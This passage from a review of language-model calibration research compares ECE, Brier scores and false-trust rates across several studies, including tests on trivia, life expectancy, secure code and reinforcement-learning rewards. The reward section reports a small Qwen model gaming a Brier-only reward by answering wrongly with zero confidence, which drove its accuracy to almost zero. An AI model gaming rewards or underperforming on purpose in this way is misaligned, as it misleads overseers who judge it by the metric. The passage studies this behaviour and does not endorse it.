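| Gemini 2.5 Flash | True-or-false trivia | 84.5% | 99.3% | +14.8 | 0.15 |
| o3 | Science | 98.1% | 82.7% | −15.4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | Logic puzzles | 36.1% | 85.6% | +49.5 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Logic puzzles | 96.5% | 81.5% | −15.0 | 0.15 |

Claude Haiku 3 has a similar ECE on trivia and science, but it is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. In every row, ECE is close to the size of the signed gap, the smallest value it could have, so nearly all the error in that row is in one direction. Difficulty also depends on the model. GPT-4o and o3 stated similar confidence on the same 86 logic puzzles, but GPT-4o got most of them wrong and o3 got nearly all of them right.

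These question sets differ in content as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only the difficulty varies. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, estimates the age at death, and states how likely the estimate is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence therefore rose as the range widened, but by less than the actual probability did.

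Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that a model's confidence falls as fast as the questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means that its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. GPT-4o had a slope of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.085, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope of 0.19 and an ECE of 0.098. GPT-4o had a slightly better ECE, even though Gemini's confidence followed difficulty much more closely. Gemini's error was mostly a similar amount of overconfidence at every level of difficulty, which is easier to correct.

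Some models may have memorised the life tables. Another language model, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in 22% of the responses. The pattern of over- and underconfidence remained in the responses with no such signs.

### Small tests, refusals and rounded numbers

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, finding a particular word in a well-known text, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each model answered all the questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100.

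The models' ECE ranged from 0.067 for the standard version of GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer had the lowest ECE, 0.053, but 200 answers are too few to show that this person was better calibrated than the best models. With 200 answers spread evenly over five to eight bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.05 to 0.07 by chance. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 among the best models are also too small to show that one is better calibrated than another.

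Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141) but a worse Brier score (0.183 against 0.149). This suggests that Opus's confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

The signed gaps show that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word lookup but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. On the unknowable facts, the stronger models typically stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right more often than that. Each type has only 50 questions, so small gaps could be due to chance.

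Refusals complicate the comparison because ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat each one as a random choice with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design. A model that refused every question would have an ECE close to zero. Its expected Brier score would be 0.1875, better than those of five of the 15 models.

Models also tend to state round numbers, which can fall on the edge between two bins, so ECE can depend on which bin includes the edge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences that non-reasoning models stated on the life-expectancy test were multiples of 5%. Suppose a model states 0.85 for 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and 0.90 for another 100, of which 80 are right. If a confidence of exactly 0.90 belongs to the bin above, the two groups are separate and ECE is 0.10. If it belongs to the bin below, the groups share a bin in which mean confidence and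 accuracy are both 0.875, so ECE is zero. Anyone who reports ECE for stated confidences should therefore specify which edge each bin includes.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

The highest ECE values come from tests designed to be hard. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 short factual questions about local culture in 11 languages, each with one correct answer. The ECE values it reports range from 34.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 68.2 for Qwen3-Next, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 39.1. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%.

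This is clear evidence of overconfidence on these questions, but the way Chen and colleagues chose them probably increased it. They tried each question five times on three language models. If a model answered correctly more than three times, they flagged the question for review and could revise or replace it. Such filtering can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 0.9 on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the filter keeps the 100 questions it got wrong and only 100 it got right, accuracy falls to 50% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.4. The effect is weaker for models not used in the filtering, but it persists if they tend to fail on the same questions.

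A single ECE for all 11 languages also doesn't show how calibration differs between them. In the main accuracy test, which used a different prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 58.5 in French and 30.1 in Japanese. If its confidence were similar in both languages, it would be much more overconfident in Japanese.

Marking errors cannot explain ECE values this high. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers in the main test, and its marks matched human marks on 98% of a sample of 600. Wrong marks on 2% of the answers could shift ECE by at most two points.

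In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to fill gaps in formal proofs and avoided the problem by having a program check every answer. They also found widespread overconfidence.

### Confident errors in computer code

Siddiq and colleagues studied a setting where confident errors are dangerous. Three models wrote 36,000 pieces of code for 100 programming tasks that invite security flaws. The researchers ran each piece and counted it as secure only if it worked correctly and withstood a test attack. They also asked the model how likely the code was to be secure.

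Besides ECE, they reported the signed gap and a false-trust rate, which is the share of all answers that were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

| Model | ECE | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.463 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.414 | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.254 | 17.5% |

The signed gaps were positive and nearly as large as ECE, so almost all the error was overconfidence. ECE alone would favour Qwen over GPT-4o-mini. But a developer who accepted all code with a confidence of 0.8 or more would accept more insecure code from Qwen.

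The false-trust rate has its own weaknesses. A model that states 0.79 for every answer has a rate of zero, even if all its answers are wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that states 0.9 for every answer has a rate of 10%.

Part of the measured overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The prompt told the models to assume that the code worked, but Siddiq and colleagues counted code that did not work as insecure. In one set of results, 35.6% of GPT-4o-mini's code worked and 14.0% both worked and was secure, so about 39% of the working code was secure. A model that correctly answered 39% would therefore appear overconfident by 25 points. When the researchers scored only working code, ECE fell by between 31% and 39%. For GPT-4o-mini it fell to 0.294, which is still substantial overconfidence.

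They also tested the models on repairing flaws in existing software projects, where ECE averaged about 0.7. The paper gives conflicting ECE values for the simpler tasks (0.46 and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, for example), so the size of the increase over them is uncertain. The paper estimates that 45% to 82% of the increase came from repairs that failed to build, which automatically counted as insecure.

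ECE and false trust diverged further in this setting. Qwen's ECE was slightly lower for PHP projects than for C projects (0.66 against 0.69), but its false-trust rate was much higher (75.8% against 54.9%).

One method gave an ECE of almost zero for all three models. It set the confidence for each task to the share of the model's 20 programs that had passed the security check. The ECE was low because the researchers calculated the confidence from the same results they compared it with, so the method cannot be used to predict security failures before the tests run.

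### Confidence that hardly varies

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. They found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often coincided with a collapse in token probabilities. Many models put nearly all the probability on one answer to every question, whether or not that answer was correct.

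ECE can miss such a collapse. It is close to zero when all the confidences are near the model's accuracy, as it was for the program that gave every patient the base rate. When they are all near 1, ECE is close to the error rate, which is 0.05 on a test where the model gets 95% right and 0.80 on one where it gets 20% right.

If the confidences are all near zero, ECE is close to accuracy, so harder tests give a lower (better) ECE. One method that Müller and colleagues tested multiplies the confidences of all the tokens in a response, which gives a number close to zero for any long answer. The method would have an ECE of about 0.95 on the easy test, where accuracy is 95%, and about 0.20 on the hard one, where accuracy is 20%.

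They distinguish this collapse from overconfidence because recalibration cannot undo it. To show it, they print a reliability diagram beside each ECE and use shading to show how many answers each bin holds.

Confidence based on the agreement among ten generated responses was much better calibrated, but it requires ten times as many responses and fails when a model repeats the same mistake.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

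Developers can also train a model to state better confidences through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher numerical reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards based on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right.

When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was rewarded only for calibration, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reward was the negative Brier score, which is at most 0. A model can always get that score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, and Qwen learned to do almost exactly that. A model that does this every time also has an ECE of 0, so the training would look like a complete success if judged by ECE alone.

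Adding 1 point for each right answer removes the incentive to fail, as long as the calibration penalty is not too large. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p² with the ordinary Brier penalty but p(2p − 1) with a doubled one. With the doubled penalty, the expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model scores better by giving up on those questions.

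Tan and colleagues then compared rewards that differ in whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. All except the reward for correctness alone give the best expected result when the model states its true chance of being right, so unlike a weighted ECE, they do not reward understatement. The table shows the expected loss when the true chance is 0.7.

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
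|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Strong lean towards overconfidence | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Correctness plus ordinary Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Strongest lean towards underconfidence | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Average confidence generally shifted in the direction the reward favoured. On BigMath, a set of mathematics questions, Qwen 2.5 was most overconfident after training for correctness alone, and slightly less so after training with the reward that strongly favoured overconfidence. The other two rewards in the table left it well calibrated. The trend was similar on other data and for two other small models, except in one case where many answers had an invalid format.

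The reward's bias towards overconfidence may not be the only cause. This reward also penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence much less than the Brier version does, so it pushed the model less strongly towards calibration.

The next table shows Qwen 2.5's accuracy. The last two columns come from HotpotQA-Modified, in which some of the passages needed to answer a question may be missing.

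| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Strong lean towards overconfidence | 31.7% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 20.5% |
| Correctness plus ordinary Brier penalty | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Strongest lean towards underconfidence | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

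With the doubled penalty, Qwen 2.5's accuracy fell by a sixth on the easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath, another set of mathematics questions, its accuracy fell to zero.

Tan and colleagues report that accuracy was largely similar under the leaning rewards and the reward for correctness alone. An exception was the strongest lean towards underconfidence on DeepMath, where accuracy on the easy questions fell from 53.1% to 33.1%. That reward doesn't encourage wrong answers, but it offers little for trying hard questions. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under the ordinary Brier version and 0.30 when only correctness counts. This weaker incentive may have slowed learning.
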